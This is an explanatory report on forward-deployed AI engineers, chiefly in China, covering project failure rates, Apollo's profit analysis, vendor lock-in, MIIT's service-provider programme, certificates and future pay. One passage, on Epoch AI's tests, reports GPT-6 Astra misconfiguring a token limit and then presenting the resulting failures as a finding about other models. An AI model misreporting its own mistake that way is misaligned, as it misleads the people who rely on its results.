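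Neither announcement explains what counts as use. A factory might qualify by using a camera that spots scratched parts, which needs no language model. Ma and Wang (2026), in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, report more detailed figures from a government research centre. In the first half of 2026, the adoption rate for AI in manufacturing's "key scenarios" was 34.2%, up 5.5 percentage points from a year earlier, but only 10.6% of manufacturers above the threshold were using large AI models to change how they work. The second figure is more useful here because forward-deployed engineers mostly install systems built on such models.

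Using a looser definition, China's economic planning agency puts AI penetration in key industries much higher, at over 80%, according to Global Times' *China’s high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation*. The newspaper's examples include a dental company in Guizhou that can now make prostheses in a day instead of a week, largely because of digital data and 3D printing. None of the Chinese percentages measures success, since a factory that has barely tried AI could count the same as one that saves millions with it.

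### How many projects stall?

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the source of the best-known figure, that only 5% of custom AI tools for businesses reach production. The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had a tool in production.

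Most of the 95% never ran a pilot, though many newspapers reported that 95% of AI pilots fail. Among organisations that did run one, one in four (5 ÷ 20) reached production. Critics objected that the sample was small and not random, that managers were judging their own projects, and that some projects had had little time to affect profits. The MIT group was developing technology for networks of AI agents, and it recommended such agents in its report as part of the remedy.

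Later surveys still show AI spreading slowly within companies. In 2026 the American research and advisory company Gartner found that only 22% of organisations had expanded AI across several business units or put it at the centre of their strategy. About 11% didn't know what their department had spent on AI in 2025, so they couldn't have calculated a return.

Agents have spread faster, but with little freedom to act. According to PYMNTS's *Apollo Says AI Has Shown ‘Zero’ Payoff Outside Tech* (2026), 89% of the executives it surveyed in 2026 were using agents somewhere in the business, while only 7% were using or testing them a year earlier. The jump is so large that the two surveys may not have reached similar companies. In the 2026 survey, 78% would let agents read company systems but not act on them, and only 2% would let them run routine work alone. Under a read-only rule, an insurer's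 agent could look up whether a policy covers burst pipes but couldn't prepare the payment, so it may save the clerk only a few minutes even if it works well.

### Apollo's search for the profits

Xataka based its complaint on an analysis published on 24 October 2026, the day before the South China Morning Post's story. In *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the American investment firm Apollo Global Management, wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". He compared seven technology giants (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The figures below come from a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia.

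| Measure | Seven technology giants | Other 493 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per worker, adjusted for inflation | From about $570,000 in early 2023 to $780,000 in the third quarter of 2026 | $500,000–530,000 throughout |
| Profit margin | From 14% in 2023 to about 30% | 9–10% |

Output per hour across the American economy is growing by 2–3% a year, about as fast as in earlier decades.

Slok's figures are good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed large American companies, but much weaker evidence that individual projects fail. A company with 20,000 workers and revenue of $525,000 per worker takes in $10.5 billion a year. An AI project that saves it $10 million raises its profit margin by about a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a chart. Competition may also force the company to pass the savings on to its customers.

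The contrast with the seven giants is also misleading. Nvidia sells AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out the computers that run AI. Much of their gain comes from selling AI to others, so it isn't evidence that they use AI better.

Many companies have also bought very little AI. Slok cites data from Ramp, a financial technology company, in which 10% of companies account for 95.6% of payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that pays for a few chatbot subscriptions can't expect a visible effect on its revenue per worker. The comparison uses only American data, and there seems to be no equivalent for companies listed in China.

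### Is poor integration the cause?

The MIT report's lead author blamed a "learning gap" and poor integration, according to Xataka. Slok gives a similar explanation in a separate post for Apollo. Software companies can put AI into their own products almost overnight, but Slok expects slow progress in sectors such as health care, banking and insurance, where companies may first have to redesign their procedures and settle who may use which data. In a survey by Gartner (2025), half of marketing technology leaders said their organisations lacked the technology and data needed to introduce agents.

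But the same survey found that 45% of those already testing or using vendors' agents thought the agents fell short of the promised results. The cause could be the installation or the agents. Some customers also hold back for reasons that better connections wouldn't remove. When Gartner (2025) asked managers of business software about agents, only 19% had high or complete trust in their suppliers' protection against hallucinations, the false answers that models produce, and 74% thought agents gave attackers a new way in.

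In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. It also blamed the models, which it considered too immature to pursue complicated business goals on their own. Models have improved a lot since then, so this explanation should matter less now. Gartner also said that many tasks sold as work for agents don't need an agent. That criticism holds up better, and it fits the Chinese factories that needed ordinary office software first.

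Slok also argues that AI lacks the context for business judgement. TechRadar's *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* quotes him listing things AI doesn't understand, including accountability, trust and unwritten rules. An engineer on site can help with some of these, for example by learning the unwritten rules from the staff. But the customer has to decide which manager is accountable for the agent's mistakes.

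### The limits of what an engineer can change

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI's abilities. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. People who point this out often stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next whether the trials could be faster.

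The same reasoning applies to an invented insurer where a claim takes ten days from the first letter to the payment. A clerk works on it for one hour, and the rest of the time it waits for documents and signatures. An engineer installs an agent that cuts the clerk's hour to 15 minutes. The claim still takes almost ten days, so the claimant notices no difference. The insurer gains 45 minutes of the clerk's time, but it makes money from this only if the clerk handles more claims or the insurer needs fewer clerks. To pay claimants sooner, it might have to let clerks approve small claims without a manager's signature. The engineer can point out the delay but would need the insurer's directors to change the rule.

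If Kapoor and colleagues are right, an engineer who only connects software will often produce a working system with little financial effect. Slok's figures stayed flat while models improved very quickly, as we would expect if their argument were correct. But the figures would also be flat if AI has had little to offer these companies so far. Kapoor and colleagues present the argument as one of the founding theses of a new research organisation that plans to study such obstacles, so it is more a starting point for research than a result.

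They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. That supports the engineers who begin with dull, checkable work. Unlike an agent that advises on strategy, one that copies invoices gives a company a result it can measure without reorganising much.

### Comparing projects with and without the engineers

Measuring the engineers' effect would require comparing similar projects with and without them. No such comparison appears to be public, for China or anywhere else.

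The closest evidence comes from the MIT report's sample, in which AI tools that companies developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools that companies built themselves. But the partners were suppliers of various kinds, not forward-deployed engineers in particular. These percentages also can't describe the same projects as the famous 5% figure, because any average of 33% and 67% is at least 33%. According to the report, the outcomes were self-reported, and other differences between the companies might explain part of the gap.

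Those other differences could even explain all of it. Suppose 100 companies are well prepared for AI, with tidy data and a director who wants the project to work, and another 100 are not. Projects succeed at 60% of the prepared companies and 20% of the unprepared ones, and hiring outside engineers makes no difference at all. But prepared companies are more likely to hire them:

| | Prepared companies | Unprepared companies | Successful projects | Success rate |
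|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired outside engineers | 80 | 20 | 48 + 4 = 52 | 52% |
| Did not | 20 | 80 | 12 + 16 = 28 | 28% |

The engineers seem to nearly double the success rate, although in this example they are useless.

Real customers probably differ in such ways too. Most companies are eager to hire elite forward-deployed engineers, according to IT Brew. But these engineers cost $586,000 a year or more, which profitable companies can most easily afford, and those companies would probably do better than average even without them. Among the 1% of companies that spend most on AI, 80.4% have venture capital, compared with 13.1% of companies with median spending, according to Ramp's data. A startup that builds its whole business around AI has few old systems to connect and no departments that have guarded their records for decades.

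The bias can also make outside engineers look less effective than they are. If customers call them in mainly for the hardest problems, these engineers may fail more often than staff who handle the easy ones, even if they are better at the work.

A cloud company could test this with a randomized trial. Alibaba Cloud, for example, presumably has more customers who want help than engineers to send. It could choose at random which suitable customers get engineers, then check a year later which customers in each group still use their system and how much it saves them. If engineers raised the success rate from 30% to 45%, the company would need about 160 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large cloud company could run a trial of that size, but it has little reason to publish a disappointing result.

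### Chinese customers with measured results

Some Chinese companies do report large gains from AI. Nanjing Iron and Steel uses 165 AI models across its production lines and puts its savings and extra earnings at more than 500 million yuan, according to World Journal's *AI領航… 中國累計建4.3萬智能工廠 樹立轉型標竿*. It delivers 98.5% of orders on time and keeps only five days of raw materials in stock. The government named its factory one of the country's 15 leading smart factories. MIIT says the changes at these factories raised production efficiency by 29% on average and cut the defect rate by 47%.

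These are probably among the best results in the country, because the government picked the 15 factories as models for the rest. About 35,000 others have only the basic smart-factory grade. The gains came from sensors, automatic machinery and better stock control as well as AI. Nothing in the account connects the gains with forward-deployed engineers.

Shandong Jinxin Air Conditioning put sensors on its textile workshop fans and used a platform from the Chinese technology company Inspur to make the fans adjust automatically. The chairman, Wu Zicai, says this reduced equipment maintenance cycles by 40%, according to People's Daily Online's *China steps up efforts to advance AI-assisted manufacturing*. It isn't clear from the article whether each repair takes less time or the fans need servicing at different intervals, nor is it clear how much of the work Inspur's engineers did.

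There seem to be no published results of even this quality for customers of forward-deployed engineers from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. The stories about small companies, such as the logistics firm in Shenzhen, end with a demonstration and a preliminary agreement.

### A forecast that most customers will give up

Gartner predicts that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will abandon the agents that engineers from AI vendors built for them, according to IT-Online's *Three-phase solution to avoid agentic AI FDE catastrophe* (2026). Gartner analyst Mukul Saha partly blames subscriptions and consulting fees, according to IT Brew's *Most enterprises will abandon vendor FDE-built AI by 2028*. Saha also worries that many customers won't have staff who can take over when the vendor's contract ends.

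The 70% is a forecast, not a count of failed projects. Comparing it with Gartner's earlier forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects doesn't show that the engineers make things worse, because the earlier forecast is about projects rather than enterprises and has a different deadline. Abandoning a system also isn't always a failure. A company might replace a custom agent in 2028 because a standard product has become cheaper, after the agent has paid for itself.

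Gartner also predicts that through 2028 fewer than 20% of these projects will turn customers' shared needs into features of the vendor's main product. If so, most of the work will look more like consulting than Palantir's model. Gartner has an interest in warning the companies that would hire such engineers, because it sells them advice, but its explanation is plausible. A customer that can't change its own agent has to pay somebody else every time a form or regulation changes.

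### Does the engineer tie the customer to the vendor?

Andrew Ng's objection, that a vendor's engineers limit the customer's later choices, would apply even if the project succeeded. In *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, Ng (2026) argues that it is hard to predict which AI service will be best in a year, so the freedom to switch is very valuable. Ng's own organisations employ some forward-deployed engineers but far more ordinary AI engineers, and Ng expects most companies to want mainly their own staff on their projects. Ng has founded businesses that sell AI courses, so Ng also benefits when companies train their own people.

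Suppose an insurer pays 2 million yuan a year for a model, and a competitor offers an equally good one for half the price. If the insurer's agent works only with the first vendor's tools and rebuilding it costs 1.5 million yuan, the insurer needs 18 months to recover the cost of switching and may not bother. If the engineer kept the model separate from the rest of the system, so that switching costs only 300,000 yuan, the insurer recovers the cost in less than four months.

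Vendors reply that the engineers aren't the main source of dependence. Cohere (2026), a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, points out that a customer can become dependent on a model or platform even if its own staff install it. Cohere considers the loss of knowledge the more specific danger, because the customer's staff will struggle to repair or change a system that only the vendor's engineers understand. Microsoft promises that customers can swap models, and AWS promises that they will gain engineering skills as well as a working system. The design firm ZURB objects that a customer who can swap models on Microsoft's cloud still depends on that cloud.

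In-house staff can also tie a company to one product, as Cohere says, but unlike a vendor's engineers, they have no reason to prefer that product.

In-house teams can also get results. *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*, by the American research company Forrester, describes a team that the ride-hailing company Uber built for itself. One kind of financial report now takes 10 minutes instead of two days, and dividing capital among 150 cities takes 30 minutes instead of 15 hours. But Uber already employed thousands of software engineers. Forrester thinks almost no enterprise can staff this work by itself yet, and recommends outside engineers as temporary help. A logistics firm with 50 employees may never be able to afford its own team.

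For such a firm, the terms of the contract matter more than the choice between outside and in-house engineers. Saha advises customers to agree from the first day on who will own the code, how the engineers will pass on their knowledge and when they will leave. A customer could also hold back part of the fee until its own staff have changed a rule in the agent, tested the change and redeployed the agent without the engineers' help.

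## How are the government and the companies trying to train more of them?

Most Chinese companies can't build a team like Uber's, so the government wants specialised firms to do the work for them. On 31 August 2026 MIIT, the industry ministry, published a notice on "AI application service providers". According to Xinhua's *人工智能应用服务商培育专项行动启动* (2026), these are companies or institutions that plan AI systems for users, install them, run them or keep them secure. The definition is wide enough to include both a large cloud company and a small software firm that installs other companies' models.

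MIIT wants a national list of more than 2,000 providers by the end of 2026 and at least 3,000 by the end of 2027. By then, each province with a national AI pilot zone (an area chosen for trying out AI in industry) should have at least 100 firms on its own list. *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers* (Chu, 2026) reports that local authorities start by surveying the providers they already have, including state-owned companies registered locally. China could therefore reach 3,000 without adding any new firms or engineers.

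### What MIIT requires and what it encourages

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) encourages service providers to "build forward-deployed engineer (FDE) teams" (鼓励服务商搭建前线部署工程师（FDE）团队). According to Yicai, the teams are to be based at users' sites and make sure that the applications work there. MIIT also encourages universities, vocational colleges and leading providers to build practical training bases together, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet.

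The notice uses the word "encourage", which leaves the decision to the company or college. Berliner Zeitung wrote that the ministry calls on technology companies to form such teams, which sounds stronger than the Chinese wording. The notice's firm instructions are for local authorities and mostly concern lists.

| Measure | Who would carry it out | How strong the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| Survey local providers and keep records on them | Local authorities | Instruction |
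| Put forward at least ten "service teams" | Each region | Instruction, "in principle" |
| List at least 100 providers by the end of 2027 | Provinces with a pilot zone | Target |
| Try out first purchases and compensation for risk | Local authorities | "Explore" |
| Set up teams of forward-deployed engineers | Providers | "Encourage" |
| Build shared training bases | Universities, vocational colleges and leading providers | "Encourage" |

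Yicai Global's *China’s MIIT to Form AI Application Service Ecosystem* (2026) reports that MIIT will also require all regions to develop people who understand business, models and security and can deliver a finished system. That is a fair description of a good forward-deployed engineer. But Yicai's longer Chinese article lists such people among the results MIIT hopes for, and gives no number.

### How the notice fits into "AI Plus"

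The notice is part of a policy called "AI Plus", which China's cabinet, the State Council, set out in August 2025. The policy's target is for the adoption rate of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The target counts devices and agents together, so sales of new phones could help meet it even if few insurers automate their claims. The State Council also called for more AI application service providers.

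In January 2026, MIIT and seven other government bodies signed a plan for factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Its targets for 2027 include 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 typical uses of AI. The plan also has several ideas that reappeared in August, such as vouchers for computing power and published directories of good providers. In April, MIIT and the National Data Administration launched a programme to bring together data and models in 20 industries, according to 证券时报's *两部门发文实施2026年“模数共振”行动* (2026).

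By August, the government had policies for the models, the data and the factories, but had said less about who would put them together. 席, the commentator who warned that custom work could turn AI companies into outsourcers, sees three real innovations in the notice: the support for forward-deployed engineers, the purchase of tokens, and the combination of first purchases with compensation for risk.

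### Help with costs and customers

A factory that wants an AI agent may need a model, computing power, tidy data and connections to its machines, and few small firms can supply all of these. In a service team, one provider leads at least two other organisations so that the factory can buy a complete system. If each of mainland China's 31 provinces, regions and large municipalities puts forward ten teams, there will be 310.

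Vouchers for computing power (算力券) typically pay part of a firm's bill for renting computers. They give limited help with forward-deployed engineering, because the engineer usually costs more than the computing. A voucher covering 30% of the invented insurer's yearly token bill of 182,500 yuan would save about 55,000 yuan, enough to pay for a little over two weeks of an engineer who costs 1.2 million yuan a year.

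The measures that bring in customers could matter more. Large companies and public bodies hesitate to buy from a supplier with no earlier customers, so MIIT suggests that regions arrange "first purchases" of new products. It also suggests compensation if a purchase goes wrong. 席 describes this as sharing risk among the government, insurers, the buyer and the provider.

Suppose an agent costs a factory 1 million yuan and has a 60% chance of working, which would save the factory 1.5 million yuan. On average the factory would save 900,000 yuan, 100,000 less than the price, so it has no reason to buy. If the local government refunds half the price of a failed project, the factory receives another 200,000 yuan on average (40% of 500,000) and comes out 100,000 yuan ahead.

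The refund can also make failure more likely, because a provider that receives the full price in any case might send a less experienced engineer. If the chance of success then dropped to 45%, the factory would lose 50,000 yuan on average despite the refund, and the government would pay 275,000 yuan per project instead of 200,000. 席 wants compensation to depend on measurable technical risks and on inspections at each stage, and wants the provider to remain responsible for its own work.

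MIIT also wants more spending on models, agents and tokens. 席 welcomes this as a way for customers to pay for AI as they use it, but he warns that tokens measure cost and not value, so a local authority could easily buy many of them and get nothing useful in return.

### Getting on the list

The entry conditions are in the notice's annexes. A provider needs at least three people who work directly on AI services, and must prove with social insurance records that it employs them. It should have completed at least 30 projects in the past three years, or ten if it has offered AI services for less than three years. For each project, it must state the customer, contract value, duration and results, and attach the contract or other proof. The numbers apply "in principle", so local officials probably have some discretion.

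These requirements are sensible because a patent or a good demonstration isn't enough to get a firm onto the list, and a company that has merely added "AI" to its name will struggle to produce 30 contracts. Shanghai ran a similar selection in 2025 for firms that bring AI into manufacturing. In its basic conditions, the city's economy and information technology commission asked for a service team in Shanghai and past customer projects or relevant research projects, but didn't specify how many projects (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025).

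But counting projects favours firms that do many small ones. If a firm with three engineers completes 30 projects in three years, and all three work on every project, each project gets about five weeks. If they work separately, each project gets about 15 weeks of one engineer's time, which is a normal length for this kind of work. A firm that spent the three years on nine difficult installations would miss the threshold, although its engineers might have learned more.

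A contract also doesn't prove that the customer still uses the system. In *以可信可用的人工智能应用服务支撑数智经济发展* (2026), Zhang Suhua and Huang Jiale, legal scholars at Wuhan University, suggest tracking providers regularly and basing financial support on the quality of the installation, its results and users' opinions. With 3,000 providers and at least ten projects each, MIIT could end up with records of 30,000 projects. Firms will describe their failures less eagerly than their successes, but the records would still be far better evidence on whether AI projects work than anything now public in China.

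Being on the list doesn't entitle a firm to a subsidy, an order or a voucher, and 席 adds that it isn't a national endorsement. Any benefits depend on the firm's local government. MIIT has promised regions that carry out the programme well favourable treatment in other policies and projects, so local officials may gain more from a long list than the listed firms do.

Yicai reports that MIIT has organised the drafting of national and industry standards, including one that grades forward-deployed engineers by ability. This part of the programme is less conspicuous, but it may matter most to the engineers. A good standard would help a small logistics firm tell an engineer who has kept an agent running for a year from one who has only given demonstrations, though a standard based on exam results would be much less useful.

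### Universities and vocational colleges

In September 2026 the government told universities to specialise in research, applied work or practical skills. Forward-deployed engineers would most naturally come from the applied universities, which are supposed to work with companies to train practitioners. Sun Xiangyang, vice-president of Anshun University, an applied university in Guizhou, writes in *发展新质生产力，需要应用型高校“承上启下”* (2026) that such universities should turn companies' real technical problems into coursework and bring in company engineers as teachers.

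Sun also says one obstacle is that most applied universities still base pay and promotion on academic titles and give staff too little credit for technical work with companies. A lecturer who spends a term helping students build an agent for a local factory may therefore fall behind a colleague who spends it writing papers.

Agreements between universities and companies are already common, but they often achieve little. Wang Meng and Cui Hanguo, who teach at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, write in *让应用型人才在产业场景中淬炼成长* (2026) that some universities file these agreements away. Employers' needs never reach the classroom, and graduates take a long time to adapt to their jobs. The shared training bases could also achieve little, since a college can open a computer lab named after a company and still teach the old course.

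Wang and Cui want older students to take part in a company project from identifying the need to producing a result. That would prepare them well for forward-deployed work. They advise companies to adjust the project to what a student can do and not to use students as cheap labour. An insurer could, for instance, let students test an agent on old claims, where a mistake doesn't cost a claimant anything.

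In November the National Data Administration and the Ministry of Education set up a committee on vocational education for data work, which will run until the end of 2030, according to Global Times' *China launches national committee to strengthen data-related talent development*. People trained in data work won't necessarily become forward-deployed engineers, but they could make those engineers' work easier, because disorganised records delay so many projects.

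None of this will produce experienced engineers soon. A student who began a four-year degree in September 2026 will graduate in 2030. ByteDance asks for more than three years of software development even for an ordinary forward-deployed post, so this student would qualify in 2033 at the earliest.

### Tencent's certificate

Companies can train people faster. On 17 August, Tencent Cloud (2026) announced a certificate in forward-deployed engineering as part of the certification programme for its Agent Development Platform. Berliner Zeitung reports that the certificate has been open to developers and partner companies since September and covers building agents and introducing them into a business. Its English name, "Front-End Deployment Engineer", is an unfortunate translation because a front-end engineer normally builds the part of a program that users see.

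Tencent added a certificate separate from its existing one for AI application engineers. 华尔街见闻 incorrectly reported that Tencent had renamed the existing certificate. Tencent Cloud's announcement doesn't include a price, a syllabus or the number of people Tencent expects to certify.

The certificate is closely tied to one platform, which limits what it can prove. In a press release about the platform, Tencent Cloud (2026) advertises nearly 40 ready-made connections to other software and more than 150 packaged skills, such as reviewing contracts and entering invoices. It also says a user can now use a single sentence to set up an assistant that answers questions from company documents, which once took more than a dozen manual settings. If so, knowing the platform is becoming less of an achievement. The harder parts of the job, such as persuading a department to share its records or deciding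 which claims a clerk must see, are the same on any platform and hard to test.

Some of what a candidate learns should still carry over to other employers. Anyone who has learned to test an agent on old cases, or to stop it from paying a claimant twice, can do the same on Alibaba's platform. Other cloud companies, including AWS and Alibaba Cloud, have offered certificates in their own products for years. Anthropic has announced a larger effort, with $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027, or $10,000 each.

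### Certificates for sale

Private course sellers reacted to the MIIT notice the day it came out, when the Chinese website China.com carried *工信部启动人工智能应用服务商培育专项行动 AI 应用人才需求加速释放* (2026), an advertisement written like a news article. It begins with the 2,000 and 3,000 targets, then recommends Shaanxi Chongyuan, a company that recruits students for certificates from MIIT's education and examination centre.

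There are 22 of these certificates in AI and data, including one for "AI agent application engineers". Students prepare for about three months and take the exam online. The only entry requirements in the advertisement are minimum ages of 16 for the lowest level, 18 for the middle and 20 for the highest. A 20-year-old is unlikely to have spent years working with customers, so employers can learn little about that experience from even the top certificate.

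The advertisement admits that the certificates aren't a licence to practise or a promise of a job, and it warns readers about courses that offer quick results for complete beginners or guarantee a pass. This advice is sound, though the seller benefits from warning people about its competitors. The connection with MIIT could still mislead a student into thinking that the ministry's new programme requires one of these certificates. Under the entry conditions that 席 describes, providers need staff, contracts and, for some kinds of work, business licences, but not certified engineers.

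### Learning on the job

Recruiters mostly want people who have already worked with customers, and a course can't provide that experience. But China has many programmers who gained it over years of installing ordinary software at customers' offices, often as outsourced workers. They know how to deal with an impatient manager and an undocumented database. They lack practice with language models and agents, which a course can provide, so three months of study might be enough for them to change jobs. Lin Ze, the engineer who got an offer within a week, had a similar background. A new graduate with the same certificate would still lack the customer experience that mattered most to the employer.

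New graduates need to accompany experienced engineers on real projects. Suppose China had 1,000 experienced forward-deployed engineers, and each took one newcomer to customers' sites for a year. There would be 2,000 after one year and 4,000 after two, if the newcomers then did the same. The number of customers willing to let a beginner work on their systems limits this growth. First purchases and compensation for risk could therefore lead to more trained engineers than the training bases do, because they create more projects. They would also make the shortage worse at first, because a new project needs an experienced engineer immediately and produces another only after a year or so.

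Providers currently have little reason to take beginners along. A trainee slows the work down and may then leave for ByteDance, and the entry conditions reward completed projects regardless of who does them. Wang and Cui propose that the government give companies tax relief and subsidies based on how many real projects they open to students and how many mentors they provide. MIIT could do something similar with its list, for example by counting a project twice if a newcomer worked on it from the first visit until the customer was using the system every day.

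## Will the high pay last?

Colleges and certificate programs will add engineers slowly, but people in other jobs can move into the role faster, and AI agents are taking over some of the work. Engineers who mainly write connecting code will probably find million-yuan offers harder to get. Those who have already brought agents into daily use at several customers should keep their premium longer, because that experience comes only from finished projects and more companies now want it.

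### Programmers looking for a way in

China has many programmers with a reason to change jobs. 최 (2026), a Korean journalist who follows the Chinese press, writes that ordinary programmers are losing their jobs at large technology companies and moving to smaller firms or traditional manufacturers. Programming, once highly paid, is becoming an ordinary occupation. Max Xiao, the recruiter in Ginger River Review, says that people who could code were scarce until recently but are now among the first to feel pressure from language models. The best AI candidates get several offers at once, while many others take their CVs to recruitment events with little success.

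Applicants also react quickly to news of demand. After the success of DeepSeek's models in early 2025, applications for AI engineering jobs rose 69.6% in the first week of the spring recruitment season (Ng and Lim, 2025, *China faces talent shortage amid DeepSeek-fuelled AI jobs surge*). By the end of that year, there were more applicants than vacancies for AI jobs on Maimai. Forward-deployed engineers are still scarce, but the title has existed in China for only about a year, and a programmer who has installed software at customers' offices needs little retraining.

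Many programmers don't want the job, however. Gergely's *Is the FDE role becoming less desirable?* quotes an American recruiter's guess that "maybe 10% of the market" wants it. The share is probably higher in China, since a programmer who has just lost a job at a large company can't be as choosy.

### Working alone for small firms

Wu Mingze, the self-employed engineer in Shenzhen, works like a one-person startup under the name "local FDE". Caixin Global reports that Wu has gained more than 8,000 followers on Xiaohongshu since May by posting about the work, and expects a bright future.

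Wu takes few customers from ByteDance because Wu's clients couldn't afford it. Self-employed engineers could hold down prices if the big technology companies start to seek smaller customers, but they are unlikely to earn a million yuan themselves. If a small firm paid 30,000 yuan for a simple agent, an engineer would need 33 such projects a year to take in 975,000 yuan before costs. The engineer would have to complete one every 11 days while also making time for business dinners.

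### Products that need less fitting

Palantir needed fewer engineers per customer once it had built their earlier work into its product. The Chinese cloud companies may take a while to do the same. The Pragmatic Engineer found in an update to its 2025 article that most forward-deployed engineers don't seem to contribute to their employer's platform, although early recruits at OpenAI and the financial technology company Ramp did.

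If the same is true in China, the tenth customer will need an engineer almost as much as the first did. That would protect the jobs for now, but it would also keep projects expensive, and Gartner already expects cost to be one reason customers abandon them.

### What agents can already do

AI agents are now good at the programming. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a test of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, on a small keyboard with no public instructions. The model learned to operate the lights and the knob by studying the keyboard's two control apps, then wrote six games that ran on the first try. Working out how a factory's undocumented inventory program works is a similar task, though a mistake there could lose an order.

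The newsletter Latent Space tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks, using more than 20 billion tokens, and concluded that such models are "fully capable AI Engineers". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can also install and test software, fix problems it sees on the screen and update customer records. Such tasks make up much of a junior forward-deployed engineer's work at a keyboard.

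Tests on whole jobs give more mixed results. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real, paid freelance assignments that took freelancers 29 hours on average. The share that the best model did well enough for a customer rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Models still often fail at programming assignments. The test also leaves out client conversations and jobs that last for months, which are the parts of forward-deployed work that are hardest to automate. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the two best models scored 53.9% and 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

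*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work and graded them as it would grade a person. In October the best-performing models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements. They did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that need judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An agent that made a similar mistake at an insurer might report a faulty connection to the policy database as a flaw in the claims model.

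A few weeks later, Epoch AI tested six models, including newer ones, and none met its standard for employees on any task, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its overall index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The result slightly understates AI's abilities, though, because Epoch AI had removed a chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work.

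An intelligent model doesn't necessarily understand what the customer wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user meant. This is one commentator's judgement of one model, but the weakness is serious when a customer, such as a factory manager, asks for "AI" but needs a parts list.

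On this evidence, the stages of a deployment divide roughly as follows:

| Stage | What agents can largely do | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Sort through notes and suggest options | Finding out what the staff really do and what the boss wants |
| Getting the data | Clean and reorganise records | Persuading departments to open them |
| Building and connecting | Write most of the code and read old programs | Granting access to live systems |
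| Testing | Run hundreds of old cases after each change | Deciding which answers are right and which mistakes matter |
| Daily use | Watch for faults and propose repairs | Approving risky actions and answering for losses |

Better models won't automatically shorten the last column. A department that distrusts other departments won't share its records just because the software has improved. Most of the executives in PYMNTS's survey would let agents read company systems but not act on them, so an agent able to connect itself to the payment system would often lack permission to do so. Companies may give agents more permission as they build up a record of reliable work, and then this part of the job will shrink too.

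Chinese engineers may feel the effect later than American ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. But Chinese models are improving too, so any protection will be temporary.

### Would cheaper projects mean fewer engineers?

Suppose a project takes an engineer 15 weeks, with six spent writing code and nine spent on meetings, access, testing and approvals. If agents cut the coding to one week, the project takes ten weeks. An engineer who costs 1.2 million yuan for a 50-week working year can then finish five projects instead of three and a third, and the cost of each falls from 360,000 yuan to 240,000.

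Whether employers then need fewer engineers depends on how many more projects customers order when the cost falls by a third. Each engineer can complete 50% more projects, so the number of projects has to rise by 50% to keep the same number of engineers busy. If it rises by less, some engineers will lose their work, and if it rises by more, employers will hire. Either way, employers have a reason to pay good engineers more, because each one who stays completes more projects.

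Eugen Alpeza, who runs the American startup Edra, thinks growing demand will outweigh the pressures that could lower pay. In IT Brew's *What does it take to become a forward-deployed engineer?* (2026), Alpeza says AI has made highly specialised software cheap, which has made forward-deployed engineers necessary. Companies that could never justify the cost of custom software can now consider it, and someone has to find out how their work is actually done.

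But customers' staff may build the simplest tools themselves. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that a sales representative at Anthropic used AI to make a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. Anthropic benefits from such stories, and its sales staff aren't typical office workers. A clerk at a logistics firm probably won't do the same soon. Even so, an engineer who only builds a small tool for one department has more to worry about than one who connects an agent to a bank's accounts.

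### Companies that hire their own engineers

American companies outside the AI industry have started to compete for the same people. Target, Barclays, Bausch and Lomb and American Express have all recently advertised for such engineers. Shibu reports that Jeff Christian, the head of the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers, said "every company" now thinks it has to do this work itself. His statement is weaker evidence than the advertisements because he earns money when companies hire. An in-house engineer also lets a company keep its data away from outside vendors.

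The shortage has already affected companies that sell AI. Jonathan Beaulier, chief revenue officer of the data company Snowflake, said forward-deployed engineers were particularly hard to recruit, and Snowflake is filling part of its team with employees from other divisions.

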